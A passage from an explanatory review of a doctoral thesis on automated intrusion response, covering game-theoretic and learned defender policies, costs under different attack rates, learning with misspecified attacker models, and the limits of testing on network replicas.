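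The simple policies got worse as the attacker learned to exploit them, while the learned policy improved. On the replica, it blocked the most attacker traffic and only slightly more customer traffic than Snort's recommendations did. (The thesis contradicts itself about the policy of acting on every alert, which blocks the least attacker traffic in one sentence and nearly all traffic in another.)

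The running example gives an idea of the expected cost of this protection against ordinary attackers. With the detector, the defender minimizes the worst-case cost by blocking on every alert. Without an alert, the defender calls with probability 0.79 and otherwise does nothing. The expected cost of this policy is 6.56 whether the address is benign or attacking, so the attacker can't raise it by attacking more often.

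| Policy | 5% attacking | 20% attacking | 50% attacking | All attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call on an alert, otherwise do nothing | 2.08 | 6.80 | 16.25 | 32.00 |
| Lowest worst-case cost | 6.56 | 6.56 | 6.56 | 6.56 |

At the usual base rate, the worst-case policy has more than three times the expected cost of the ordinary one. Its expected cost is lower only if more than 19 percent of addresses are attacking. A defender who expects attackers to react but doubts that they could push the rate that high would do better with the ordinary policy.

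Assuming that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses also raises the expected cost. Few attackers profit when a company blocks an innocent customer. The guarantee of 6.56 holds whatever the attacker wants, but a policy fitted to the attacker's real motives can have a lower expected cost, as the commitment to random calls did. To fit such a policy, the defender has to know those motives, which may be harder to estimate than a base rate.

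### Defending with the wrong model

A game-theoretic defender still needs a model of the network and the attacker, and that model may be wrong in a way the defender hasn't considered. In 2017, security researchers first took the NotPetya malware for a version of Petya, a program that encrypts files for ransom. Many organizations responded as they would to ransomware, which delayed an effective response because NotPetya was meant to destroy.

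Hammar, Tao Li, Stadler and Quanyan Zhu propose a method for such cases in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (2024), which became the fifth study in the thesis. The defender assigns probabilities to several candidate models and updates the probabilities with each observation. At each step, it draws a model according to those probabilities, looks a few moves ahead in that model, and assumes a simple base policy takes over afterwards. The attacker does the same. The earlier pessimistic method for checking identities also dealt with an unknown adversary, but it raised the estimated probability of attack instead of learning over time.

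The researchers prove that the probabilities settle on the candidates that fit the observations best, though even these can be wrong. Suppose the detector raises an alert for 10 percent of benign addresses, but the defender considers only two models of it, with rates of 5 and 20 percent. With enough benign traffic, the defender settles on 5 percent, the closer fit, and treats each alert as twice as strong as it is. If the base rate of attack is also 10 percent, the defender then puts the probability of attack after an alert at 0.64 and blocks. The correct probability is 0.47, at which the expected cost of blocking is 6.2 higher than that of calling.

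Both sides can also settle into a stable pattern where each acts sensibly given its own mistaken model and sees no evidence that favors another candidate model. In tests on a replica, Hammar and colleagues found that the method adapted to changes in the network and settled on a policy faster than current reinforcement learning methods.

### From replicas to live networks

Testing a policy on a replica of a network is much better than testing it only in simulation. On the replica, the attack scripts exploit real software flaws, the detector produces real alerts, and a response such as changing a firewall rule has side effects that a simulator might omit. But the KTH researchers used the same replica to estimate the alert probabilities and to test the policies. Their tests therefore show whether a policy works despite the simulator's simplifications, but not whether it works on a network that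 wasn't used to train it.

The users on the replicas also vary much less in their behavior than real ones. In Hammar's first two studies, new users arrive at a steady average rate of 20 per period and choose services at random. The replicas leave out unusual but harmless events, such as a large backup on Friday night or a password forgotten after a vacation. Such events cause false alarms, so a policy could block far more customers on a live network than on the replica.

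The language-model studies start from logs of real software under attack, but a recorded incident can't change when the defender does something new. The researchers compare a proposed action with a reference response or ask another model to judge it. Neither test would catch a sensible-looking action that fails because the administrator lacks a password.

For safety reasons, Hammar didn't run the game-theoretic policies on the target network. Le and Stadler plan to use an industrial testbed and to add safety constraints, which their present model lacks. These constraints matter in a water plant, where resetting a controller at the wrong moment could cause an accident. Hammar and colleagues also plan trials in which security operators use the language model's advice. They mention that IBM has launched a commercial response service based on language models but give no results for it.

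A live trial would be slow even if a company agreed to one. To distinguish a policy that stops 95 percent of intrusions from one that stops 80 percent, researchers would need about 75 intrusions under each policy. They could learn sooner how often a policy would interfere with customers by recording the actions it recommends without carrying them out. But this wouldn't show how an attacker responds to a block or whether a reset removes the intruder.
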